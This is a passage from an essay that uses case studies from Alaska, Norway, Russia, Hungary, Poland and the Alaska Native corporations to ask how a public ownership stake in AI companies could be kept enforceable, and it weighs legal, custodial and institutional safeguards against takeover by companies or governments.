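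Bill Wielechowski, a sitting state senator, and two former legislators sued. The 1976 amendment sends the fund's income to the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law", and they argued that the dividend law was such an exception. If they were right, the money would go to residents automatically, and no governor could veto it.

In *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (Winfree 2017), the state's Supreme Court rejected this argument. Alaska's constitution forbids the legislature to reserve revenue permanently for one purpose. The court held that the amendment made an exception for money going into the fund but not for money coming out. Alaskans therefore had no right to the next dividend, even after 34 years of payments, and it "must compete for annual legislative funding" like any other programme. The court had described the transfer to the dividend as automatic in a 1994 case,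 but it said that description was not binding because nobody had asked it to decide the question then.

Alaska's dividend formula is still law, but the legislature pays what it chooses. In 2018 it began to draw on the fund's earnings for ordinary spending, and the fund now covers 50% to 60% of state operations, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). Each dollar paid in dividends therefore leaves a dollar less for schools and health care, unless the state replaces it from savings or taxes.

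In 2025 Alaska residents received $1,000, about 26% of the roughly $3,800 they would have received under the old formula (Fortune (2025)). It was the smallest dividend in the state's history after inflation, according to KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD* (2026). In 2026 a state House committee voted for a full dividend, again about $3,800, which would have used up about half of the state's savings. The full House cut it to roughly $1,500, and leading senators wanted $1,000. The final figure, including a $200 payment towards energy costs, was $1,200 (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount* (2026)), about 32% of the formula amount.

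Voters still have some influence. In a 1999 advisory vote, more than 80% opposed using the fund's earnings for government, and politicians left the dividend alone for another 17 years. *Juneau Empire* also notes that since 2020 legislators have approved larger dividends in election years. The table's figures up to 2024 come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*.

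| Election year | Dividend | Following year | Dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,022 | 2017 | $1,100 |
| 2018 | $1,600 | 2019 | $1,606 |
| 2020 | $992 | 2021 | $1,114 |
| 2022 | $3,284 | 2023 | $1,312 |
| 2024 | $1,702 | 2025 | $1,000 |
| 2026 | $1,200 | | |

The pattern appears only from 2022, and war had pushed up oil prices in both 2022 and 2026, so elections may explain less of it than they appear to in the table. Voters also could not get the full dividend back by electing a governor who wanted it. Mike Dunleavy won the 2018 election after promising to restore it, but the legislature refused him year after year. A proposal to write the dividend into the constitution failed in the state House in 2024.

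State Senate President Gary Stevens defends the smaller payments by arguing that the fund's contribution to public services is also a dividend, since without it Alaskans would face an income or sales tax (KTOO's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026)). That is true, and many families would rather have a working school than a larger cheque. But the article also cites economists who compare dividend cuts to a regressive tax, because the same payment is a larger share of a poor household's income. A family holding out in a dispute also needs cash for rent, which school spending doesn't provide.

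Most of the enforcement system worked. The state kept accurate lists of recipients and paid more than 600,000 people each year, and anyone could sue the government. The system failed recipients only on the size of the payment, which the court found they had never had the right to decide.

### Norway: a fund that nobody can claim against

Norwegians have even less of a legal claim on their oil fund, which is worth about €2.1 trillion. Under the *Act relating to the Government Pension Fund*, the state owns the fund. Citizens hold no shares in it and have no right to a payment. They cannot sue it, because the Act gives it no rights or obligations towards anyone and bars it from appearing in court.

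Such a fund comes under pressure from politicians who want to spend more than it earns. The Act limits them in two ways. First, money can leave the fund only for the state budget, and only by a resolution of the Storting, Norway's parliament. Second, the government may not borrow to pay for the budget while the fund still has money, except for short-term borrowing in special cases. Without the second rule, a government could leave the fund untouched and borrow the extra money instead.

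The Act does not specify how much the Storting may withdraw. A 2001 guideline ties spending over time to the fund's expected return after inflation. The finance ministry first estimated this return at 4% a year and lowered its estimate to 3% from the 2018 budget. It advises spending less than that in normal years so that the state can spend more in a recession.

Parliament could override the guideline by simple majority, but it has stayed close to it. Withdrawals were 2.6% of the fund's value in 2024, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026*. For 2027 the government proposed withdrawing 2.7%, or NOK 608.4 billion (Solsvik and Wagner, 2026, *Norwegische Regierung will mehr Geld aus Staatsfonds entnehmen*). That is roughly NOK 109,000 (€10,000) per resident, all of which goes to public services and tax relief.

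Norwegians have no claim on the fund that they can enforce, so its survival depends on how the political parties behave. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2025* (2025) credits broad support from successive governments and parliaments. The current government has no majority and must negotiate each budget with four other parties. In late November 2026 the budget was still five votes short, and the main dispute was over fuel taxes, according to Moja Norwegia's *Budget 2027* (2026).

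The Storting also decides what kind of shareholder the fund should be. In November 2025 it ordered the fund's managers to postpone decisions based on ethics, such as excluding a company, for almost a year while a committee reviewed the rules (Katz (2025), in *Norway*). A citizen who disagreed could only vote for another party.

Keeping to the guideline has been fairly easy so far because the fund has grown so quickly. Governments have been able to spend almost 50% more in 2027 than in 2024 while taking a nearly constant percentage of the fund. The same growth has made the state more dependent on the fund, which pays for more than a quarter of the budget. In early 2025 the fund's value fell from over NOK 20,000 billion to just under 18,000 billion in about two months, then recovered. The parties would find it much harder to restrain spending during a fall that lasted ten years.

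Because the Act requires the fund to invest abroad, no Norwegian company could cut off its income by suspending dividends, which is an unusual strength in a domestic dispute. Like the foreign charity in the earlier example, the fund helps the public hold out but imposes no loss on the other side.

### Russia: from equal vouchers to a few owners

From October 1992, any Russian citizen could pay 25 roubles for a paper privatisation voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. About 144 million people, nearly the whole population, took one. They could use it to bid for shares in state companies, put it into an investment fund or sell it.

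A 1991 law had provided for named accounts, but the reformers around President Boris Yeltsin replaced these with vouchers that anyone could buy and sell. They did so partly because they wanted investors to build up holdings large enough to control company managers. Concentrated ownership was therefore one of their aims, although they did not intend the form it later took.

Part of that concentration came from voluntary sales. Consumer prices rose about 26-fold in 1992 and vouchers paid no income, so many families sold theirs for the equivalent of a few dollars. The price never rose much above $20. Other families put their vouchers into one of about 600 voucher funds, which collected around a third of all vouchers. Many of these funds failed or never paid a meaningful dividend. Families that sold at least received the market price, but nobody yet knew what the companies were worth, and people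 who needed money for food right away could not wait to find out.

Managers gained control in a different way. Most companies chose a scheme that let their workers and managers together buy 51% of the voting shares, at prices based on accounts drawn up before most of the inflation. By 1994 employees owned well over half of the typical privatised company, which on paper was a large transfer of property to ordinary workers.

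But the workers rarely voted as a group, and managers could fire a worker who sold shares to an outsider or voted against the director. The job often came with housing and childcare. Many managers also controlled the list of shareholders. In 1994 the Krasnoyarsk aluminium smelter deleted a foreign-backed trading company's stake of about 20% from its register. If a smelter could do this to a large investor with lawyers, a worker with a few shares had little hope of enforcing his rights. Managers could also sell the company's output cheaply to firms they owned, which left no profits for other shareholders.

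The loans-for-shares deals came after the voucher programme had ended and involved the state's remaining shares. In late 1995 the government needed money and borrowed from a small group of banks, giving them stakes in a dozen large companies as security. Some of the banks helped run the auctions in which they were bidding. One bank obtained 38% of Norilsk Nickel, a huge metals producer, for a loan of $170 million. The government did not repay the loans, and the lenders then sold many of the stakes to companies connected to them.

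According to a study by the economists Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky, 22 Russian business groups accounted by 2003 for about 40% of sales in the industries it covered. The loans-for-shares deals explain only part of this concentration. The political scientist Daniel Treisman points out that the deals covered few companies and that many of Russia's richest men made their fortunes in other ways.

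Selling too cheaply therefore explains only part of how ordinary Russians lost their stake. Those who sold gave up their shares legally, and stronger courts would not have prevented it. Those who kept their shares needed an honest share register, honest accounts and a court that would rule against the local factory director, and they often had none of these. In the loans-for-shares deals, the government gave away assets it held for the public.

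### Hungary and Poland: personal accounts taken back

In the late 1990s, Hungary and Poland began requiring many workers to pay part of their pension contributions into accounts in their own names, each with a known balance. Private funds invested the money. By 2010, about three million Hungarians had such accounts, together worth around 10% of the country's yearly output.

Both governments came to see the accounts as a burden. Contributions to them could not pay for current pensions, so the state had to borrow to cover the gap. After the 2008 financial crisis, taking over the accounts was a quick way to reduce deficits and debt.

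Late in 2010, the Hungarian parliament offered savers in private pension funds full state pension rights and a cash payment of any investment returns above inflation if they returned to the state system with their money. Savers who wanted to stay in their private fund had to declare this in person by the end of January 2011, and they would earn no further state pension even though their employers would still pay contributions for one. About 97% of savers returned to the state system.

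The government attached a large penalty to keeping the accounts, so it did not need to confiscate them. In bargaining terms, it lowered the savers' disagreement payoff by threatening a second claim that they also depended on. A year later it withdrew the threat but redirected all further compulsory contributions to the state, including those of the roughly 100,000 people who had kept their accounts. It used much of the money it had collected to reduce debt and cover the budget.

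The courts gave savers little help. The Hungarian parliament had restricted the Constitutional Court's power to review tax and budget laws a few weeks before it passed the pension law. The European Court of Human Rights declared a saver's complaint about the reform inadmissible in 2013, in *E.B. v. Hungary (No. 2)*.

In February 2014, Poland made its private pension funds transfer 51.5% of their assets, worth about 153 billion złoty, to the state social insurance institution. This time, savers had no say over the money already in their accounts. Most of the transferred assets were government bonds, which the state cancelled, immediately reducing its official debt. Savers received an equal credit in a state account, which grows in line with the economy. Part of their future contributions would also go to the state unless they asked to send it to a private fund. About 2.5 million savers, roughly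 one in six, asked for this.

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal upheld the main part of the reform in November 2015. It treated the contributions as public money collected for social insurance, so moving them did not amount to taking private property. The Supreme Court had already taken a similar view in 2008. The Tribunal objected to a rule that had banned the funds from advertising, but the period for choosing had ended more than a year earlier.

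In exchange for their claim on shares and bonds, the savers received a promise of a higher state pension, and someone whose fund had invested badly might have gained. But the new claim, like an American Social Security pension, was easier for a later parliament to cut. The episode also suggests a danger for universal basic capital. Savers could not sell their holdings or withdraw the money before retirement, which made it easier to argue that it had never been fully theirs.

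The funds' records were orderly and precise, which made the transfer simple. The savers lost because parliament changed the rules and the courts accepted the change.

### Alaska Native corporations: shares that people cannot sell

Alaska's Native peoples obtained their shares when their unsettled land claims were holding up a valuable oil pipeline. Oil companies wanted to build it after finding a giant field at Prudhoe Bay in 1968. The claims had weak legal protection, because the US Supreme Court had ruled in *Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v. United States* in 1955 that the government could take land held only by ancestral title without paying for it.

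Under the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971, Native Alaskans gave up their land claims in return for $962.5 million and about 44 million acres, an area larger than England. The money and land went to new companies, including 12 regional corporations and more than 200 village corporations. Nearly 80,000 people became shareholders, typically with 100 shares in a regional corporation and often another 100 in their village corporation.

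Congress banned the sale of these shares for 20 years. From December 1991, anyone could have bought them and gained control of the land. As the date approached, Native leaders feared that poor shareholders would sell and that outside companies would buy up whole regions. They also feared that creditors and tax collectors would take land from corporations in financial trouble.

The shareholders had no constitutional right to keep the ban, so they needed a new law. The Alaska Federation of Natives, which had helped negotiate the original settlement, campaigned for one on their behalf for several years, and Congress passed amendments in 1987 that took effect early the next year. The ban on sales now continues unless a majority of a corporation's shareholders vote to end it. The amendments also shield undeveloped land from most taxes and creditors, and they let corporations issue shares to people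 born after 1971, who had received none.

None of the regional corporations has ended the ban on selling shares. Shareholders can give or leave their shares to relatives, but an heir who is neither Native nor a descendant of a Native generally cannot vote them. Half a century after the settlement, the descendants of the original shareholders still control the companies and most of the land.

Keeping the shares did not guarantee an income from them. Steve Colt, an economist at the University of Alaska, estimated that by 1993 the regional corporations had lost about 80% of their original cash in ordinary business ventures. Oil, timber and a temporary tax concession rescued several of them. Dividends have varied greatly between corporations, and shareholders who needed money in a bad year could not sell their shares.

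The courts helped resolve a dispute between the regional corporations. The 1971 law requires each one to share 70% of its timber and mineral revenue with all of them, because some regions had oil and others had almost nothing. Corporations with rich land resisted, and the others sued. The corporations could pay for a case that a single villager could hardly have afforded, and after years of litigation they agreed in 1982 on detailed rules for sharing the money.

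### What made claims last

| Case | Personal title | Resale | Constitutional protection | Organised defenders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska dividend | A yearly payment, if approved | Nothing to sell | For the fund's principal only | Voters, but no permanent body | Fund intact, dividend about a quarter of the formula in 2025 |
| Norway | None | Nothing to sell | None specific to the fund | Most parties in parliament | Fund intact, withdrawals near 2.7% |
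| Russia | Vouchers, then shares | Free | Weak in practice | Managers, but not small shareholders | Ownership concentrated |
| Hungary | Named account | Not allowed | Weak after limits on the court | Few | About 97% returned to the state system |
| Poland | Named account | Not allowed | Did not cover the contributions | Pension funds, under an advertising ban | 51.5% of assets moved |
| Alaska Native corporations | Named shares | Banned unless shareholders vote otherwise | For corporate property, not for the sales ban | Native federation and the corporations | Control kept |

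Individual ownership protected people less than one might expect. Hungarians and Poles had individual pension accounts and lost them within a few years of their governments deciding to act, while Norway's fund has lasted for decades without giving any citizen a claim. This counts against the claim in *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* that a stake is hard to take away from its owners. A defender could answer that the pension accounts were only partial ownership, since the holders could neither spend nor vote the assets in them. The Native corporations, whose members own shares and vote them, fit the argument much better.

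Russia and the Alaska Native corporations offer the clearest contrast on resale. Both gave equal holdings to people who were mostly poor, but only Russia let them sell immediately. It is hard to know how much a ban on sales would have achieved in Russia, which also had ruinous inflation and weak courts. Managers who could delete a shareholder's name from the register did not need to buy the shares. Alaska's ban worked within a legal system that would have punished managers for deleting names.

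Alaska offers the best evidence on constitutional protection because its constitution protects the principal of the Permanent Fund but not the dividend paid to residents. The same politicians left the principal alone and cut the dividend by more than half. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of protection, since politicians had less need to touch the principal while its earnings could pay for so much. It still shows that the wording has to be exact, because the 1976 amendment preserved the fund for future generations but guaranteed nothing to the residents who were supposed to benefit from it.

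Organisation seems to matter at least as much as the legal text. The Native shareholders were protected only by an ordinary federal law that was about to expire, but they had a body that could lobby for years. More than 600,000 people receive the Alaska dividend, far more than ever held Native shares, but they also use the schools and roads that compete with it for state money, so they do not share a single interest. The Hungarian savers had to decide individually, within weeks, whether to defy the government.

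The Hoover Institution observes that the wealth in Norway's oil fund came from petroleum revenue, whereas the Sanders bill would take shares from private companies. The public would then own part of companies still run by managers who had opposed the transfer. Norway's fund spreads its money over thousands of companies, none of which has much reason to cheat it in particular. Small shareholders in a Russian factory depended on managers who wanted to be rid of them, and a public that owned half of a reluctant AI company might be in a similar position.

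Six claims are too few to separate these influences, and the countries differed in many ways at once. More seriously, the holders in every case could still work, vote and protest. Norwegian taxpayers fund most of their state's budget. Russian miners went on strike over unpaid wages throughout the 1990s, and Polish voters removed their government in 2015, though mostly for other reasons. Native Alaskans won their shares because they could delay a pipeline. None of these cases shows what happens to a claim when the state and the companies no longer need the people who hold it.

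Alaska is the closest case to such a test. The state has had no personal income tax since 1980 and now draws more of its general revenue from the fund than from any other source, so it depends unusually little on its residents' incomes. It has not become a dictatorship, and it has kept paying a dividend every year. But as the government came to need more of the fund's money, it took a larger share of the earnings, even though residents could vote against every legislator who approved this.

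## Designs meant to keep the claim enforceable

Alaska's politicians could choose the dividend amount each year, so better records would not have preserved the full dividend. Anyone designing a public stake in AI should therefore first address the part of the arrangement most likely to fail.

Suppose four of the five links behind the nurse's dividend each have a 90% chance of holding, but the payout decision has only a 30% chance. If the links are independent, *p*, the chance that all five hold, is 0.9⁴ × 0.3, or about 0.20.

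| Repair | *p* | Public gets with a 5% stake | Public gets with a 50% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 5.9 | 13.9 |
| Make the four strong links perfect | 0.30 | 6.4 | 18.5 |
| Raise the weak link to 0.9 | 0.59 | 7.7 | 31.6 |

Controllers would respond to any repair. If they could no longer block the payout, they would put more effort into falsifying the accounts or influencing the courts, so the other links might not stay at 0.9.

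### Protecting the payout

A constitutional amendment would have to protect the fund's capital, set the payout, and let any citizen sue for it. Alaska made the mistake of protecting only the capital. The amendment could, for example, require the fund to pay out 4% of its average value over the previous five years. If the fund's value fell from 100 to 50, the payout would fall from 4 to 3.6 in the first year, while a payout based on current value would fall to 2. The Sanders bill averages monthly values within a single year, which would help little in a long dispute.

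This protection is rigid. A fund worth 50 that pays out 3.6 is spending more than 7% of its value, and the legislature could not redirect the money to hospitals in an emergency. In the United States, an amendment also needs the approval of 38 states. Controllers could also weaken the protection without repealing it. Friendly judges could interpret it narrowly, or insiders could move assets out of the companies the fund owned, which would shrink the fund and its 4% payout.

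An ordinary law that makes payments automatic is much easier to pass. Social Security pensions, for example, are paid without a yearly vote, even when Congress fails to pass a budget. The Sanders bill, by contrast, leaves each payment to Congress. The government's existing shareholdings have no payment rule, and according to Fortune (2026), their income returns to the government with no specific use set in advance.

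Suppose the House, the Senate and the President each have a 60% chance of favouring the dividend in a given year. If all three must approve each payment, and they decide independently, the payment goes out only 22% of the time (0.6³). If the payment is automatic unless all three agree to stop it, it goes out 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). But if one party controls all three and they always agree, the payment goes out 60% of the time under either rule. Automatic payment protects citizens against deadlock and delay, but not against a united government that wants to stop paying.

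It also cannot create cash when companies declare no dividends. A fund that kept a tenth of its assets in cash and safe bonds could pay out 5% a year for two years without receiving a dividend or selling a share. If the reserve earned three percentage points less than shares, holding it would cost about 0.3% of the fund's value a year. The bonds should not all come from the fund's own government, which could cancel them, as Poland's government did.

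Missed dividends could also carry an automatic penalty. The New York Stock Exchange requires something similar for preferred shares, which have first claim on a company's dividends. After six missed quarterly payments, preferred shareholders can elect at least two directors. A family with two months' savings could not wait that long, so a public stake would need a faster penalty.

### Shares of the same class as the founders'

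The Sanders bill would give the public the same classes of shares that founders and investors hold. Suppose a company pays a dividend of 100, of which 5 goes to the public, 20 to the founders and 75 to other investors. If the law requires equal treatment within a class, the board can withhold the public's 5 only by withholding the other 95 too. Pension funds and rival companies that own shares would then have their own reasons to object.

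This design deters theft better than it deters delay. An unpaid dividend stays in the company, so the founders still own their part of it. Banks will also lend to founders against their shares while they wait, but few would do so for someone with a small holding.

Companies can also pay their owners by buying back shares. Suppose a company worth 1,000 spends 50 on its own shares, and the public owns half the company but sells nothing. Private shareholders receive all 50. The public ends up with about 53% of a company worth 950, so it has lost no wealth, but it receives no cash to spend on needs such as rent. If the fund instead sold shares in proportion to its stake in every buyback, it would receive 25 and still own half the company.

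Even with a shared class of shares, insiders can overpay a supplier they own. Trammell and Ho suggest that new ownership structures could let minority shareholders veto certain changes to company policy. A veto over deals with insiders would suit this problem well, but it would also slow down honest deals, and its holder could demand favours for not using it.

### Trustees and auditors who can refuse

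The Sanders bill protects its commissioners fairly well from AI companies' influence. They could not own shares in one, have worked for one in the previous two years, or take a job with one for five years after leaving the commission.

The commissioners have much less protection from the President. The bill sets the same limits on dismissing them as the law set for members of the Federal Trade Commission. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down those limits in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), eleven days after Sanders released the bill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Congress probably can no longer protect members of commissions from dismissal if the commissions exercise executive power, which includes carrying out Congress's instructions "against private parties".

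A court could easily call the AI commission's power executive, because the commission would sit inside the Treasury and push private companies towards goals set by Congress. Its lawyers could argue that it was only a shareholder, since it would vote shares and would not write regulations or bring prosecutions.

The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted 5–4 to leave a governor of the Federal Reserve in office. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that the majority relied on the central bank's unique history, which a new AI fund would not share. The ruling was also provisional, and the President may try again to remove the governor after giving her notice and a chance to respond. The fund's trustees could instead be placed under Congress, since Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies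 Unconstitutional* notes that the Court left open whether Presidents can freely dismiss officials of legislative agencies. But the trustees would then depend more on Congress, which controls the payout.

The Congressional Research Service also mentions voting rules as a way to limit a President's influence. If five of the seven commissioners had to agree, four members of one party could not act alone. But a President could stop the commission from acting by dismissing three members and not replacing them, and company managers would gain if half the shares went unvoted. To prevent that, the law could pass the votes to elected delegates whenever the commission could not act.

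A private trust would put the trustees outside the President's control. Universities, unions and state governors could each appoint some of them, so that nobody chose a majority. But voters could not easily remove bad trustees.

Auditors need similar independence. The fund should choose and pay them, because an auditor who depends on the company for work has a reason to accept its figures. The U.S. Senate text would also require large business customers to report what they bought from each AI company, so that investigators could check declared sales against an outside source. If a company declared sales of $10 billion and its customers reported $14 billion, investigators could look into the difference. Customer reports would catch hidden sales more reliably than inflated costs, and a company could avoid the check by selling through foreign subsidiaries.

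### Spreading the records and the assets

Records are easy to copy, so several institutions can each keep the share register. Suppose five do, each has a 70% chance of staying honest in a dispute, and courts accept whatever version at least three of them give. If the five are independent, courts will accept the correct register about 84% of the time, compared with 70% if only one institution keeps it.

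A fund can divide its assets among five custodians. If each custodian independently has a 30% chance of freezing its part, the public still keeps 70% on average, as it would with one custodian. But the chance of losing everything falls from 30% to about 0.2%, which matters a great deal to families who have no other income.

Placing some of the custodians abroad makes it less likely that one government could freeze every account. It also gives foreign governments power over the fund. In 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, and a similar freeze during a dispute between countries could cut off a citizens' dividend. Foreign custody gives little protection to shares in a domestic company, because the company can refuse to pay the custodian. A determined government could also order its trustees to bring the assets home and could arrest those who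 refused.

Foreign custody therefore works better if the fund also owns foreign companies. A fund that owned shares in many companies besides the AI developers would also not depend on a few boards. In the hypothetical country, an AI stake that should pay 4.5 but has a *p* of 0.59 gives the public about 7.7. If the fund exchanged this stake for shares in unrelated companies that should also pay 4.5 and are 90% reliable, the public would receive about 4.05 from them whether or not it reached a deal. With its usual 5 from the bargain, its total would be about 9.1.

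The public would give up its votes in the AI companies and might miss much of their growth. Whoever controls those companies could also raise the price of AI services until other companies' profits disappeared. Foreign companies that buy AI services from other suppliers would be safer from this than domestic ones.

### Shutdown keys that many people hold

If citizens could shut down data centres themselves, they could act even if police refused to enforce a court ruling. Sharing the keys among many people makes bribery harder, but this protection can collapse if keyholders become only somewhat more likely to give in. In the earlier example, the controllers needed at least 41 of the 100 keyholders to give in to block a shutdown. They succeed about 1% of the time if each keyholder independently has a 30% chance of giving in, and about 80% of the time if that chance is 45%.

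Choosing keyholders by lot for short terms, from different regions and occupations, would give the controllers less time to identify and bribe them. It would also leave an important decision to inexperienced people. Keyholders could test the switch every few months by briefly stopping a few machines, since an untested switch might not work. Controllers could respond by building data centres without switches, so the keyholders would also need inspectors who could find those data centres.

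### Creating the stake early

The public can best demand these safeguards while employers need its work and politicians need its votes. Alex Bores argues in *AI Is Moving Fast* that demanding shares after companies have captured the value will be far harder than creating the right structures now. Bores, a New York state legislator, met industry opposition when he ran for Congress in 2026. Super PACs funded by AI billionaires spent heavily against him, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). Trammell and Ho also warn that the politically feasible options may begin to shrink even as technology makes possible more ways to distribute control over machines.

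Waiting also changes who pays. Fortune (2026) reported in June that industry sources expected a voluntary gift to the government of perhaps 1% to 5% of each company. At the time, three AI-related companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. A compulsory levy imposed before such a sale falls mostly on founders, employees and early investors, while one imposed afterwards also falls on pension funds that paid full price. A levy that doubled the number of shares could cut the value of a pension fund's $100 share to about $50. The levy therefore has many more opponents after a sale, although the same pension funds become useful allies once a public stake exists.

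Polls suggest that a public stake is popular, though perhaps not firmly. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June 2026 about a proposal to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Support was 69% among the 849 who read that "a Senator" had proposed it and 64% among the 841 who read that the senator was Sanders. This gap is within the margin of error for comparing the two groups, which is nearly six points. Among Republicans, support was 59% without Sanders's name and 48% with it, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

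Only 21% of the first group were strongly in favour. The question had no "don't know" option and did not mention existing shareholders. Another question in the survey, about who should settle disputes over AI safety, offered a "not sure" option, and 35% chose it. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* reported the 69% result alongside objections about property rights and investment, which the survey question had left out.

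Other surveys found less support for ownership in particular. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), 1,000 adults surveyed in early June could choose any number of policies from a list. The largest share, 39.9%, chose an AI tax that would pay everyone a dividend, just ahead of free retraining. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) describes a much larger survey in which people read brief arguments for and against 79 policies. Job and training policies won significantly more support than ownership schemes.

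Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* reports that nearly every group preferred a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits, though it gives no sample size. The youngest adults leaned towards ownership stakes and public funds. But when the investment company DealMaker surveyed more than 2,000 adults, Generation Z was the least interested in wider access to AI investments, at 55% (Randall, 2026, *Most Americans want retail investors to share in AI gains*). The two results are compatible, because young people may want to receive a stake without spending their own savings on it.

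These polls somewhat strengthen the case for acting early. Politicians could win votes now by supporting a public stake, but many supporters have not heard the opposing arguments, and some would settle for a cash payment, which would be easier to withdraw.

### The case for waiting

Nobody knows which AI companies will last, and their shares may be overpriced. In DealMaker's survey, 63% of respondents thought ordinary investors risked buying at inflated prices after insiders had taken most of the gains. These risks are a good reason for a government not to spend public money on AI shares today. They are a weaker argument against a levy, which would give the public shares at no cost, although it might discourage investment. A law can also cover companies that do not exist yet, as the Sanders bill would, with the Treasury updating the definition of a large model every year.

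A greater danger is making a bad arrangement permanent. If lawmakers in 2027 gave citizens a constitutional right to a share of AI software profits, and most income later went to the owners of chips and robots, the public's claim would be secure but worth very little.

Suppose the public could win a 10% stake today, or spend five years learning how to design one worth 50% more. Waiting is better only if the public has more than a two-thirds chance (10 ÷ 15) of still being strong enough to demand the stake. If the public has a 5% chance each year of losing that strength, it has a 77% chance of keeping it for five years, so waiting is better. If the yearly risk is 10%, the chance of keeping it falls to 59%, so acting now is better.

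A constitution could protect the public's right to a percentage of all AI-related capital and leave the list of companies and assets to a review every ten years. If the old terms continued until the reviewers agreed on new ones, those who control the capital could not end the public's stake by blocking the review.

### Triggers and warrants

Bores proposes a compromise between acting now and waiting. His AI Dividend would start only after sustained falls in the share of people working or looking for work, pressure on wages in affected industries, or rapid productivity growth without new jobs. He has not published exact thresholds. Part of the money would come from warrants, rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. The government would set that price so high that the warrants would pay off only if the companies became extremely successful.

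Suppose an AI company's shares trade at $200, and the government receives warrants to buy 10% of them at $300 each. If we ignore the effect of new shares on the price, exercising the warrants would be worth the following amounts.

| Share price | Gain on each warrant | Equivalent to owning |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Nothing | Nothing |
| $400 | $100 | 2.5% of the company |
| $600 | $300 | 5% of the company |
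| $3,000 | $2,700 | 9% of the company |

The company gives up little unless it does very well, so it has more reason to resist later than at the start. In 1980, Chrysler gave the US government warrants in return for loan guarantees. When its shares recovered, Chrysler asked the government to surrender the warrants. The Treasury instead auctioned them in 1983, and Chrysler bought them back for $311 million. The claim held because the government was much less dependent on Chrysler than the company had been on its help.

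Warrants are a poor source of income during a dispute. If the share price fell from $400 to $300, shareholders would lose a quarter of their money, but the gain from exercising a warrant to buy at $300 would fall from $100 to nothing. Warrants also pay no dividends and carry no votes until the government exercises them. Their value depends on commercial success rather than job losses, and AI could replace millions of workers while competition between developers kept profits and share prices low.

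A trigger based on job losses follows the harm more closely, but payments may start too late, because the losses that trigger them also take away workers' power to strike. Whoever measures the losses could also come under political pressure. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures. Several independent bodies could calculate the trigger, and payments could rise gradually so that nobody would gain much by moving a figure just below a threshold.

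A better compromise is to transfer the shares now and let the trigger decide only how much of their income citizens receive. Until the trigger is met, the fund could reinvest the rest. When the job losses came, the public would already be the registered owner, with votes and trustees. To deny the public its claim, the controllers would have to take the shares away rather than just refuse to hand them over.

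### Who enforces the safeguards

Every design so far relies on someone to enforce it. A constitution needs judges to uphold it, judges need police to carry out their rulings, and police need someone to pay them and keep them honest. No public stake is safe if this chain has to end with an enforcer whom nobody can corrupt.

But the chain does not have to end. Each participant may enforce the claim because the others would penalize it for not doing so, much as Trammell and Ho's rich taxpayers pay for the courts that punish tax cheats. Suppose the controllers would save 100 by stopping the dividend, but need a bank, a court and the police to cooperate. If each would lose 40 by cooperating, through lost customers, authority or shares of its own, the controllers would have to pay them 120 in total, so the dividend survives. If each would lose only 30, the controllers could pay all three a total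 of 90 and stop the dividend.

Expectations matter as much as these losses. A judge who thinks the police have already given in may see no point in ruling against the controllers. The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in 1997 that constitutions help by giving people a shared idea of what counts as a violation, so that they can resist together. A rule that every citizen receives $1,000 on 1 October does this better than a promise of a "fair share", because everyone can see on 2 October whether the money arrived.

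The argument requires the bank, the court and the police to be independent of one another. The table compares how well the designs hold up against a company that does not control the state and against a government acting without the companies' help.

| Design | How a company might defeat it | How a government might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional payout | Move assets out of reach of the fund | Appoint friendly judges |
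| Automatic payment law | Stop dividends until the reserve runs out | Repeal the law |
| Same class of share as founders | Delay dividends for everyone | Take the public's shares and compensate other owners |
| Trustees and auditors | Hide costs in other companies | Dismiss or arrest them |
| Assets and custody abroad | Cut off services to the foreign companies | Order the trustees to return the assets |
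| Shared shutdown keys | Win over enough keyholders | Seize the keys |

Most of these safeguards would remain in place if the company and the government distrusted each other. The government could punish the company for hiding profits, and the company could fund a lawsuit if the government seized shares. State governments, foreign courts and rival AI companies could add to this protection if each stood to lose something when the public's claim failed.

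If one organisation controlled the police, the share register and the payment system, more safeguards would add very little protection. In the example of the bank, the court and the police, that organisation would not need to offer any of them 40, because it could order all three to comply. Citizens might still hold shares abroad or have a computer at home, but the organisation could block transfers from foreign banks and cut off the electricity.
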